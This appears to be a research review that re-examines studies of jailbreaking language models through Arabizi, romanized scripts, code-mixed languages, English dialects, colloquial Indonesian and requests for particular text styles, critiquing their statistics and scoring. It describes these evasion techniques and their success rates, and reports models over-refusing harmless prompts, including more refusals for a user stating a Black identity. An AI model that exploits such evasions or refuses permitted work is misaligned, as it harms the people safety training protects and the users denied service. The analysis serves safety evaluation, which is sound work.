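*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that tracked misunderstandings. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, both now obsolete, on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, an English benchmark. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts into MSA, and the team proofread the translations and converted them into three romanized forms: Arabizi with its usual digits, Arabizi with the nearest English letters in place of the digits, and the transliteration that learners and scholars use, with accented letters such as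 *ḥ* and *ṣ*.

The team reviewed the replies manually because many were hard to score automatically. One model, asked about a bomb, wrote about an Egyptian desert of that name. The team sorted the replies into direct refusals, advice (a warning or a lawful alternative instead of the requested content), translations (the model only translated the prompt or put it back into Arabic script), misunderstandings and unsafe answers. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4.

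| Form of the prompt | Direct refusal | Advice | Translation | Misunderstanding | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA in Arabic script | 92.12 | 3.08 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| Arabizi with digits | 11.73 | 5.38 | 18.46 | 60.96 | 3.46 |
| Arabizi without digits | 13.08 | 19.23 | 11.15 | 46.35 | 10.19 |
| Transliteration | 13.27 | 22.50 | 23.46 | 28.65 | 12.12 |

Direct refusals fell from 92% in Modern Standard Arabic to 13% in Arabizi without digits, but most of the replies that replaced them were not unsafe. Misunderstandings rose to 46% of replies, advice to 19% and translations to 11%. Unsafe answers rose from 2.5% to 10.2%, or from 13 prompts to 53.

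That rise, from 13 to 53, is too large to be chance. Even if none of the original 13 prompts were among the 53 in Arabizi, which is the case least favourable to a real difference, the McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.00001. In Arabizi with digits, which looks more like what people type, the count rose only from 13 to 18. A net change of five prompts cannot reach significance on this test, however the two sets overlap.

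Claude 3 Sonnet followed the same pattern at a lower level. In Arabizi without digits, its direct refusals fell from 98% to 46%, it misunderstood the prompt in a third of its replies, and the number of prompts it answered unsafely rose from one to 24.

### Correcting for comprehension

The raw unsafe response rate understates how often GPT-4 went wrong on the requests it did understand, because misread requests also count in the total. A simple correction leaves out the translations and misunderstandings:

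*corrected rate = unsafe / (direct refusals + advice + unsafe)*

For GPT-4 in MSA, this is 2.50 / 97.70, or 2.6%. In Arabizi without digits, it is 10.19 / 42.50, or 24%. The table shows percentages corrected in the same way for every form and both models.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, corrected | Claude 3 Sonnet, raw | Claude 3 Sonnet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA in Arabic script | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
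| Arabizi with digits | 3.5 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Arabizi without digits | 10.2 | 24.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Transliteration | 12.1 | 25.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The correction matters most for Arabizi with digits, where GPT-4's raw rate barely changed. GPT-4 understood only 107 of those prompts and gave harmful answers to 18 of them.

The corrected rate of 24% is still imperfect, because the prompts that a model understands are not a random subset. Requests in short, common words are easier to read in an unusual spelling. If the harm in those requests also tends to be obvious, GPT-4 would have refused more of them than of the rest, and 24% is too low for the full set. If they tend to be vague requests that models answer in any script, 24% is too high. GPT-4 translated or misread 299 of the 520 prompts in Arabizi without digits. Depending on how it would have responded to those prompts had it understood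 them, the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 10% to 68%.

Selection cannot explain the rise itself, though. GPT-4 understood 221 prompts in Arabizi without digits. Even if these included all 13 prompts that drew an unsafe answer in MSA, their unsafe rate in MSA would be only 5.9%.

The sorting is also uncertain, because GPT-4 may have understood prompts that it only translated. Counting every translation as understood and safe lowers the 24% to 19%. A refusal does not prove that the model understood the prompt either. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated prompts cited copyright, which Al Ghanim and colleagues attribute to particular word combinations rather than to the request. Excluding those refusals raises Claude's corrected rate for transliteration only from 3.1% to 3.6%.

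Part of the effect may come from unusual spelling in general. The team also tested English leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and GPT-4's corrected rate rose from 0.4% in ordinary English to 4.8% in leetspeak.

A bigger problem is that the prompts were not real Arabizi. The team converted the MSA text letter by letter, and Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so the words for "sweet" and "pen" became *7lw* and *8lm*. Arabizi writers include vowels, as in *7elw*, and usually write in dialect. GPT-4 would probably have understood natural Arabizi better than these strings of consonants. It is unclear whether it would then have refused more often or given more harmful answers.

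### Newer models and other languages

Newer models still refuse less often in Arabizi. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports a test of ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 200 harmful requests per script. Every model's refusal rate was lower in Arabizi than in Arabic script, by 22.5 to 89 percentage points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script but 11.5% in Arabizi. Refusals also fell sharply for Hindi in ITRANS, a scheme for typing Indian scripts in Latin letters.

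These figures count refusals, not harmful answers, so the models may have refused less partly because they did not understand some requests, a limitation noted in the paper. But refusals returned when the models decoded the text into ordinary writing before answering, so they could work out at least some of what the romanized requests meant, even though they did not refuse them. Evidence from inside the models, discussed later, may help explain why.

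Zbib and colleagues also put their 730 prompts into Arabizi. The table sets the percentages that each model refused beside its MSA figures.

| Model | Harmful, MSA | Harmful, Arabizi | Harmless, MSA | Harmless, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8 | 70.0 | 10.8 | 45.0 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 93.3 | 43.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3 | 83.8 | 16.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.2 | 22.9 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
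| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All five models refused fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi, and for Fanar and the two Qwen models the drop was far larger than in Egyptian or Levantine. The drop was smaller for ALLaM and Llama 3, but they also refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Llama 3 already had trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in Egyptian, and it did much worse in Arabizi.

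The classifier that labelled these replies was right on 77.5% of the Arabizi replies that people checked, compared with 87.5% to 95% for the other forms of Arabic. That error rate could account for much of the drop for ALLaM and all of it for Llama 3, but it is too small to explain the drops of 50 to 63 points for the other three models. GPT-4o-mini generated the Arabizi prompts. Two annotators judged 22 of 30 prompts natural or mostly natural and six understandable but unnatural, and found that two had an invalid or changed meaning. The prompts are more natural than letter-by-letter conversions but still noticeably different from what people type.

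Llama 3 8B refused 84% of harmful Arabizi prompts in one of the two tests, while its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 11.5% in the other. The difference could come from the model version, the prompts, the scoring or how the testers produced the Arabizi. A single figure for the effect of Arabizi is therefore of little use, even for one family of models.

*BanglaShield* (2026) tested whether language models recognise harm by having them label the same prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. The models were unreliable even in Bangla script, where they labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe, though they wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the safe ones. When the prompts were romanized, they labelled 63.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. Cohere's Command A+ did worst, labelling 87.8% of the romanized unsafe prompts as safe. Google's Gemma 4 showed no significant change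 in its overall score, so a model can avoid the problem.

### Does IndicJR contradict the Arabizi results?

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models in twelve South Asian languages and found results that, at face value, suggest romanization makes models safer. The average "jailbreak success rate" was 0.755 in native scripts, 0.416 in romanized text, and 0.488 in text that alternated between the two line by line. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, by between 0.23 (Tamil) and 0.43 (Urdu).

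The jailbreak success rate in this comparison counts decisions to comply, not harmful answers. The tasks were harmless ones built on Wikipedia text, each placed inside an adversarial wrapper, meaning surrounding text that pressures a model to set its instructions aside. The model had to reply in a fixed data format with a decision to comply, refuse or abstain. A reply in the wrong format counted as an abstention, which lowered the success rate.

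A model could therefore score as safer in romanized text because it understood the task less well, got the format wrong or refused harmless work. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri let the models reply without the required format, every model "failed" on at least 93% of the wrapped tasks, meaning that it did the harmless task.

The two studies can both be right, because a model that handles romanized text poorly could produce both results. It would be less likely to recognise the harm in an Arabizi request, so refusals would fall. It would also be less likely to produce a valid decision to comply with a harmless task in romanized Urdu that requires a strict reply format, so "jailbreaks" would fall too. Over-refusal would also reduce "jailbreaks" in the second study. ALLaM refused about four times as many harmless prompts in Arabizi as in MSA, and *IndicJR*'s scoring would count that change as an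 improvement in safety.

It is hard to tell from the published figures which of these happened. For seven of the twelve models, the success rate and the abstention rate add up to more than 100%, although they are defined as alternatives. The two rates may have different denominators, or one of them may be wrong. The drop also ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 1.5 and the Indian model Sarvam 1 to 0.64 for Gemma 2, and a property of romanized text itself would not explain such a spread.

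A single example in the paper points to a real conflict. Several models answered a harmful request in Odia when it was written in native script but often refused it when it was romanized. The benchmark includes 1,800 plainly harmful prompts without wrappers, so running those in both scripts and reading the replies would settle the matter for these languages.

### Transliteration in Minionese

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) machine-translated 385 harmful AdvBench prompts into 17 other languages and gave several versions of each to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Llama's "attack success rate" for Hindi was 15% in native script and 99% in Latin letters. For Korean, Aya's rose from 14% to 98%.

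This rate counts every reply that a classifier did not label as a refusal. The team's filter for incoherent replies checked only their language, their length and whether their characters were valid, so a fluent English reply to a misread question would pass. In the 2024 Arabizi data, counting every non-refusal as a success would give GPT-4 a rate of 83% in Arabizi with digits, whereas the human readers found unsafe answers to 3.5% of the prompts. The high rates in *Minionese* are therefore good evidence that small models stop refusing when the script changes, but poor evidence of how often those models then help with something harmful.

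Some of the low rates are suspicious as well. Qwen's rate was 90% in standard Scottish Gaelic and zero in "romanized" Scottish Gaelic. Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change almost nothing. Yoruba, which also uses Latin letters, went from 75% to zero on the same model. Ifebi and colleagues read the near-zero rates as a sign that vulnerability depends on a language's script, but a fault in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely to me, because such a small change to the text is unlikely to have such a large effect.

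### Prompts that mix languages

The first studies of code-switching used mixtures of languages that nobody speaks. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) used GPT-4o to combine translations of each of 315 harmful prompts into a single sentence containing up to ten languages, and almost eight on average. The table compares these mixed prompts with the English originals on six of the models they tested. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was unsafe and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. All figures are percentages.

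| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, blended | Understood, English | Understood, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 29.5 | 94.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 26.0 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 3.2 | 95.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 33.6 | 97.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 46.7 | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 43.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

The paper's table does not support its headline claim that blended prompts succeed 46.7% more often than English ones. For five of the six models, the unsafe rate roughly doubled or rose slightly more than that, a larger relative increase than 46.7%. The increases ranged from 2 to 26 percentage points. The 46.7% figure happens to match Qwen 1.5's unsafe rate on the blended prompts.

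Unsafe answers rose even though comprehension fell, so correcting for comprehension makes the effect larger. Assuming GPT-4o understood every prompt it answered unsafely, its corrected rate of unsafe answers rose from 15% in English to 39% in mixed-language prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate stayed very low throughout. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the prompts in training, since most come from a dataset that Anthropic published.

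These results show that the models' safety training did not extend to strange multilingual text. They are little evidence of how the models respond to a bilingual person's ordinary messages, which usually mix two languages, or occasionally three, in patterns that other bilinguals recognise.

*Minionese* mixes English with only one other language at a time, but it switches between them by a fixed rule that doesn't reflect how people talk. On Llama, mixing English with Yoruba or Zulu gave success rates of 82% and 85%, and on Aya both rates were 62%. The rates count misread prompts as successes here too, but comprehension is probably a smaller problem because much of each prompt remains in English. Prompts entirely in Yoruba or Zulu had even higher success rates on Llama (100% and 97%), so mixing in English made Llama somewhat more likely to refuse.

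Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) did not make that comparison in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They made more natural mixtures, in which one of ten languages supplied the grammar and about 60% of the words, and English supplied the rest. They compared these with English-only prompts on three small models, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. On requests that are harmful in any culture, the average rate of harmful replies rose from 9% to 68% for Phi 4B, from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B and from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B.

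These effects are large, and the judge looked for harmful content, not just missing refusals. But there was no version wholly in Hindi, so the rise could come from the familiar weakness of small models outside English rather than from mixing languages. It is also doubtful that the English and mixed results are properly paired. All the English rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 74, but most of the mixed rates do not, so the two sets are probably based on different numbers of replies.

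*BanglaShield* provides the missing comparison with plain Bangla. Mixing in English lowered the models' average classification score by only 2.4 points, while romanization lowered it by 7.8. The models were labelling prompts rather than answering them, but the result fits the view that much of the apparent effect of code-switching comes from the other language or the script.

Few of these studies use text that people mixed themselves. Participants in *Going PLACES* (2026), a project that tested image generators with people in the Global South, wrote prompts in their own mixtures of languages. The researchers ran safety filters on the original prompts and on versions with the non-English parts machine-translated into English. In one comparison, the filter flagged 5.27% of all prompts as unsafe in English but passed them in the original mixture. These made up about a quarter of the prompts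 it flagged in English. In another comparison, the filter missed 2.13% of all prompts in this way. Natural code-switching can evidently get past a filter by accident, but much less often than results from synthetic blends suggest. The tests covered only the filters, and an image generator might refuse or misread some of the prompts that a filter lets through.

### How well newer models understand romanized mixtures

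The 2024 comprehension failures may no longer matter if newer models read this kind of text well. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, sentiment and the detection of toxic text. The instructions mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all in Latin letters, at three levels of mixing. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the models.

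| Model | English | Light mixing | Medium mixing | Heavy mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Sarvam 30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept about nine tenths of its English accuracy under heavy mixing, while Mistral 3B lost almost half. Most of the loss came with the lightest mixing. The small differences between the three mixing levels make this less surprising. The levels are nominally 25%, 50% and 75%, but they average 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 on the team's own index of mixing.

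Small differences in this benchmark deserve caution. Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B have the same scores, to the decimal, in every column. Three different models would not produce identical results, so at least two of those rows are presumably copying errors.

In 2024, GPT-4 misread or merely translated 57% of the prompts in Arabizi without digits. Claude Opus 4.6's modest loss of accuracy suggests that strong models now misunderstand far fewer prompts, at least in widely used Indian language mixtures. If so, the raw unsafe response rate is a better guide to their safety than it was to GPT-4's. The 2026 Arabizi results come from open-weight models, so they don't show how often a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 would answer a harmful romanized request.

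Toxicity detection was among the hardest tasks, with most models scoring below 50%. Das and colleagues attribute this to safety training in English. The toxic passages consisted almost entirely of Indian-language words at all three levels, so the result reflects romanized text more than language mixing.

### Weak language skills that pass for safety

A model with poor command of a language can look very dangerous or very safe, depending on how the tester counts useless replies. Two studies of African languages show models wrongly appearing very safe for this reason. The studies compare separate languages rather than varieties of one, but the same error can occur with any form of writing that a model handles badly.

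In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. A judge model scored all 500 replies as safe refusals but rated the language of 96.2% of them as low quality. On 200 harmless Hausa prompts, Qwen scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness. The team read examples and found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all, so its perfect refusal rate reflected weak Hausa rather than good judgement.

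*Minionese* tested the same model in other African languages and reached the opposite conclusion, with attack success rates of 96% in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba. Qwen may really behave differently in these languages, but the scoring rules alone could account for much of the difference. The Hausa study counts an irrelevant reply as safe, while *Minionese* counts it as a successful attack.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and in English translation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply separately for its handling of safety and for the quality of its language. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for safety in English but 32 in the African languages, where its language score fell from 74 to 8. Many of its failures to help with unsafe requests came from broken or incomplete replies, which the paper calls "incidental non-assistance". The safety gap nearly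 closed for GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model that writes the African languages well. It scored 99 for safety in English and 97 in the African languages, with language scores of 99 and 86.

A separate label for failed replies avoids both errors. *TukaBench* (2026), another test in African languages, sorts replies into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which cover misunderstandings and replies that miss the point. Moving from English to an African language mainly increased deflections. The rate of harmful answers rose for some models, stayed level for others and fell for the rest.

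## Experiments on English dialects, colloquial style and slang

English dialects share a script and most of their vocabulary with standard English, so a model should misread them less often than it misreads Arabizi. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested African American English (AAE, called AAVE in many papers), a rule-governed dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Their main claim is that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that cuts refusals to near zero, but their counts point to another cause for most of the drop.

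### A biography or a line of dialect

Haq and Saldías tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, on 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The prompts came from BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias in generated text. The models had to respond with one short sentence. Haq and Saldías used six versions of the instruction that preceded the prompts.

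Three versions were in standard English and opened with a short biography that described the user as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. The other three had no biography. One, the control, gave a plain instruction in standard English, and the other two put the instruction into AAE or Singlish. The unfinished sentence was in standard English in all six versions.

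Each dialect is therefore represented by a single line of text, and any quirk of that line affects every result for the dialect, even across thousands of replies on many topics. The AAE line begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and continues, as printed, "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which is garbled in any variety of English. Haq and Saldías describe the Singlish line as dropping the pronoun "I" and using "lah" and the particle "one", but the printed line keeps the pronoun, has "leh" instead of "lah", and uses "one" only as a number. They drafted the lines with help from a language model and checked them against published descriptions of the dialects, and they acknowledge that lines by native speakers would be more natural.

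The design also lacks two useful combinations. No prompt has both a biography and a dialect, and no biography leaves out race or nationality.

### Where the drop in refusals came from

Haq and Saldías found refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "please provide". They sorted the matches into hard refusals, which state that the model can't or won't answer, and soft refusals, which ask for the full prompt or more context instead of completing the task. Qwen produced neither kind in about 13,200 replies, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone, which received 2,201 prompts in each version.

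| Instruction | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, Black identity stated | 630 | 7 | 637 | 28.9% |
| Standard English, White identity stated | 440 | 15 | 455 | 20.7% |
| Standard English, Singaporean identity stated | 408 | 6 | 414 | 18.8% |
| Standard English, no biography (control) | 95 | 5 | 100 | 4.5% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 3 | 119 | 5.4% |
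| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 18 | 0.8% |

The "jailbreak" claim compares prompts that state the user's identity with prompts written in a dialect. Gemma refused 637 prompts when a biography stated that the user was Black, and 119 when the instruction was in AAE with no biography. With no biography and the instruction in standard English, it refused 100. Removing the biography therefore accounts for the entire drop, and switching to AAE led to 19 more refusals.

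Refusals fall by 396, from 414 with a stated Singaporean identity to 18 in Singlish. Removing the biography again accounts for most of the drop (314, or 79%), and Singlish accounts for the other 82.

AAE did not reduce refusals compared with the control. There were 119 refusals with AAE and 100 with the control, a difference that could easily be chance. If the two sets of replies were independent, a gap that large would arise about one time in five with no real effect. A paired test would be better, but the paper does not report how many prompts were refused in only one of the two versions. The keyword search for refusals also adds some noise. Two reviewers checked 504 replies and agreed with every refusal it had flagged, but found that it had missed two or three among the other 336. That error rate is close to the gap between AAE and the control.

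The claim of near-zero refusals seems to come partly from how Haq and Saldías set up their regression. They label all three prompts without a biography, including the control, as "implicit", and several of their headline figures for dialect combine all three. The clearest case is the "implicit" effect of −4.17 in log-odds. The regression's baseline group is White, and the "implicit" White prompt is in standard English, so this figure measures the effect of removing a biography, not of using a dialect. The reported 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal also includes the control.

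The regression also predicts a refusal rate of about zero for AAE, although the observed rate is 5.4%. Gemma often refused some sentence openings but hardly ever refused most of them. This probably explains the mismatch, because the predicted rate for a typical opening can be close to zero while the average over all openings is higher.

Refusals fell well below the control only for Singlish. The difference between 18 and 100 is too large to be chance, regardless of how the two sets of prompts overlap. It is less certain that Singlish itself caused the drop, because the instructions also differ in wording. The instruction is for a "short sentence answer" in the Singlish line and for a response "to this prompt" in the control. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were requests for missing text, so a slightly clearer instruction might prevent most of them in any variety. Testing several Singlish lines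 and several standard ones would show whether the effect persists when the wording changes.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Haq and Saldías did not test harmful requests. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, some of them on sensitive subjects, and the original endings are public. A model that refuses to finish one is over-refusing, so a lower refusal rate means better service. Calling that a "jailbreak" is misleading. Haq and Saldías say future work should test whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

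Few of the refusals look like safety decisions either. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were hard refusals. Most of the others were requests for the rest of the prompt, which is a natural response to a fragment such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user doesn't get the sentence and has to ask again. They argue that real confusion about the fragments would be equally common in every version, so the excess refusals must come from "identity-driven guardrails".

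That argument is right that something about the biographies changed Gemma's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the cause was a safety guardrail. A biography may make the exchange look like the start of a conversation, where asking a question is normal. For example, one reply to the user with a stated Black identity completed a sentence about Algerian anarchism, offered to elaborate and wished him luck with his sales work. A model that responds this chattily is also more likely to ask what the user meant. The words "I need help" are probably not the trigger, since both dialect lines contain a version of them.

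The comparison between stated identities is the study's strongest result. Changing one word of the biography from "White" to "Black" added 182 refusals, or 8.3 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. A Black user who mentions his race would get worse service from Gemma than a White user who does the same. That is a fault, but it isn't a dialect effect, because it comes from what the user says about himself in standard English.

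Haq and Saldías warn that the penalty could carry over between conversations if a chatbot stores users' identity in its memory. This depends on where the biography goes. They write that it goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, but their printed template puts it at the start of the user's message. It would be easy to test each placement.

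The biographies also complicate the design suggested earlier for Arabic, in which an MSA prompt states the user's country. On Gemma, even the White biography raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 20.7%. If a prompt that mentions Morocco got a different reply from one with no personal details, the cause could be Morocco or the presence of any personal detail. To tell which, the tester would need a third prompt with an uninformative detail, such as the user's job.

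This experiment gives no evidence that AAE by itself weakens refusals, and a null result for AAE in Qwen 2.5, covered later with the fine-tuning evidence, is consistent with this. But the experiment is a weak test, because someone who speaks AAE would write the whole message in it, while the prompts given to Gemma and Qwen had only one line of dialect before a sentence of encyclopedia prose.

### Slightly more negative answers

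Haq and Saldías also measured the content of the replies that were not refusals. A classifier estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each text was to express negative regard for the people in it. Because some Wikipedia sentences describe crimes or persecution, they subtracted the score of the original sentence:

*gap = negative regard in the reply − negative regard in the Wikipedia sentence*

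Averaged over both models and adjusted for topic and prompt, the gap was 0.006 higher in AAE than in the control, and 0.016 higher in Singlish. The Singlish difference is statistically significant but small. The gap typically varies by about 0.17 between replies to the same prompt, so the Singlish difference is about a tenth of that variation and the AAE difference is less than a twentieth. The gap was 0.03 higher for Qwen than for Gemma, roughly twice the Singlish difference.

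The paper's larger changes again include the control. For example, the estimated effect of the topic on the gap shrinks from −0.066 with a biography to −0.039 without one for politics, and from −0.078 to −0.053 for religion. Haq and Saldías interpret this as dialect eroding a protective layer. Since a third of the prompts without a biography are in standard English, dialect can't be the whole explanation, and the biography may matter more here too.

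Refusals also create a selection problem, because a refused prompt has no reply to score. Gemma refused far more prompts when they included a biography, especially on politics, so some of the most controversial sentences are missing from the results for prompts with a biography. This matters less for AAE, which had nearly the same refusal rate as the control.

The examples that Haq and Saldías quote do not support their claim that the dialect replies about a former US congressman are blunter. One, a mention of his conviction for corruption, appears in their appendix as part of Qwen's answer to the control prompt. Another, a phrase about time in prison, occurs in Gemma's replies both to AAE and to the White biography. Gemma's Singlish reply mentions no wrongdoing.

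The last measure is similarity to the Wikipedia original, where typical scores are near 0.9. Compared with the control, AAE replies scored 0.003 lower and Singlish replies 0.007 higher, differences a reader would be unlikely to notice. The abstract's claim that dialect prompts did better than standard English ones therefore holds for Singlish but not for AAE, unless the comparison is with prompts that include a biography. Some of the biography replies had chatty additions, such as offers of more detail, which would lower their similarity to an encyclopedia sentence even when the facts were the same.

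None of these measures covers the judgments a model makes about an AAE speaker, such as whether to recommend them for a job. The next section discusses those judgments.

### Formal and colloquial Indonesian

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) directly compares registers on harmful prompts. The team selected 500 prompts in formal Indonesian and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in colloquial Indonesian. Native speakers then reviewed and edited all the rewrites for accuracy and fluency, a stronger check than most of the Arabic dialect translations had. Unlike Haq and Saldías, the team changed the register of the whole request.

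The prompts cover familiar harms, such as help with crime, and harms specific to Indonesia, such as ethnic stereotypes, insults to local religions and advocacy of regional separatism. The team adapted translated prompts to local life, for example by replacing a US social security number with the Indonesian identity number. A GPT-4o judge answered a set of yes-or-no questions in Indonesian about each reply, and a reply counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The table gives the unsafe response rates in percent and the change in percentage points.

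| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | +6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.0 | 18.2 | +3.2 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | +2.2 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.4 | 13.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | −7.4 |

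Eight of the ten models gave more unsafe replies in colloquial Indonesian, but most of the increases are small. The average change is +1.2 points, or +2.2 without Sailor2. The test has 500 prompts, so two points is ten prompts.

A McNemar test is possible for three models, because we know how many prompts drew an unsafe reply in only one register. Register had a clear effect on two of these models, in opposite directions. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesian, replied unsafely to 50 prompts only in their colloquial version and to 19 only in their formal version. For Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, the numbers were 32 and 69. Both differences are significant (p < 0.001). For GPT-4o, the numbers were 15 and 11, which is no evidence of a difference.

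SahabatAI is built on Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 gave few unsafe replies, and almost the same number in formal and colloquial Indonesian. SahabatAI gave about three times as many as Gemma 2 in formal Indonesian and four times as many in colloquial Indonesian. The extra training that improved its Indonesian may have weakened its refusals, and more so in the colloquial register that people use in chat. Comparing two models can't establish this, because their developers also made other choices, but developers who adapt a model to a language would do well to repeat the safety tests in both registers.

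Sailor2's lower rate of unsafe replies in colloquial Indonesian is harder to explain. It may have understood some colloquial prompts less well, in which case the drop doesn't show safer behaviour. Prompts about malicious uses, such as help with crime, account for 13 of the 37 fewer unsafe replies. A confused reply would most often be harmless in that group, because a harmful answer there has to be competent. This explanation is a guess, because the judge had no label for misunderstanding.

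Most of the extra unsafe replies concern sensitivities specific to Indonesia. These account for 9 of the 15 from SEA-LION and 6 of the 10 from SeaLLMs, while unsafe replies about malicious uses rose only from 6 to 8 for SEA-LION and stayed at 2 for SeaLLMs. The Indonesia-specific category includes treating supernatural claims as scientific fact, which is very different from helping someone commit a crime. A casual question about ghosts may also invite a casual answer that plays along, which would then count as a safety failure even though its tone suits the user.

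Changing the register has much less effect than changing the language. SEA-LION's rate was 14.0% in colloquial Indonesian but 25.0% in Javanese and 25.8% in Sundanese, two regional languages of Indonesia. GPT-4o's rates in Javanese and Sundanese, however, were close to its rate in colloquial Indonesian.

Azmi and colleagues then trained Sailor2 on 2,014 other harmful prompts, all in formal Indonesian, each with a safe reply from GPT-4o. On the test prompts, its unsafe replies fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian and from 164 to 29 in colloquial, a reduction of just over 80% in both. Safety training in formal Indonesian therefore carried over almost completely to colloquial Indonesian. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the training, because the training and test prompts come from the same collection and cover the same kinds of harm. The test also has no harmless prompts,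 so the trained model may be refusing more of those too. Its scores on six tests of Indonesian knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but multiple-choice tests would not reveal over-refusal.

### Requests for a particular kind of text

A user can also ask for the answer in a certain form, such as a list or a news story. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, call the words that request the form a style pattern, such as "create a list of" in "create a list of healthy snacks". They took 2,134 harmful prompts from seven existing safety tests, used GPT-4o to reduce each one to a phrase stating its core intent, and gave both versions to 36 models.

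Thirty-two of the 36 models had a higher unsafe response rate on the full prompt than on the bare phrase. The difference was largest for Mistral models and small or negative for the Gemma and Llama families. Xiao and colleagues conclude that wording unrelated to the intent makes models less safe, and that existing tests overstate how often models fail on the intent itself.

That conclusion goes too far, because the shortening often removes content as well as style. A bare phrase isn't a request, so a model may respond by defining the topic or asking what the user wants. Some cuts also remove part of the intent. One full prompt asks for detailed instructions that work without specialised tools, and the shortened version loses both the request for detail and the condition about tools. In an example that GPT-4o was given to imitate, the shortened phrase drops the user's wish not to get caught.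 If a model gives less harmful detail after such a cut, it may be responding correctly to a milder prompt.

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of this problem. It paired each of 50 harmful intents with six requests for different forms of answer. Averaged over the 36 models, a request for a list raised the unsafe response rate by 1.5 percentage points, code by 3.5, a legal document by 5.1, a poem by 10.2 and a news story by 13.4. A request for an answer in Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7 points on average, with increases in 31 of the models.

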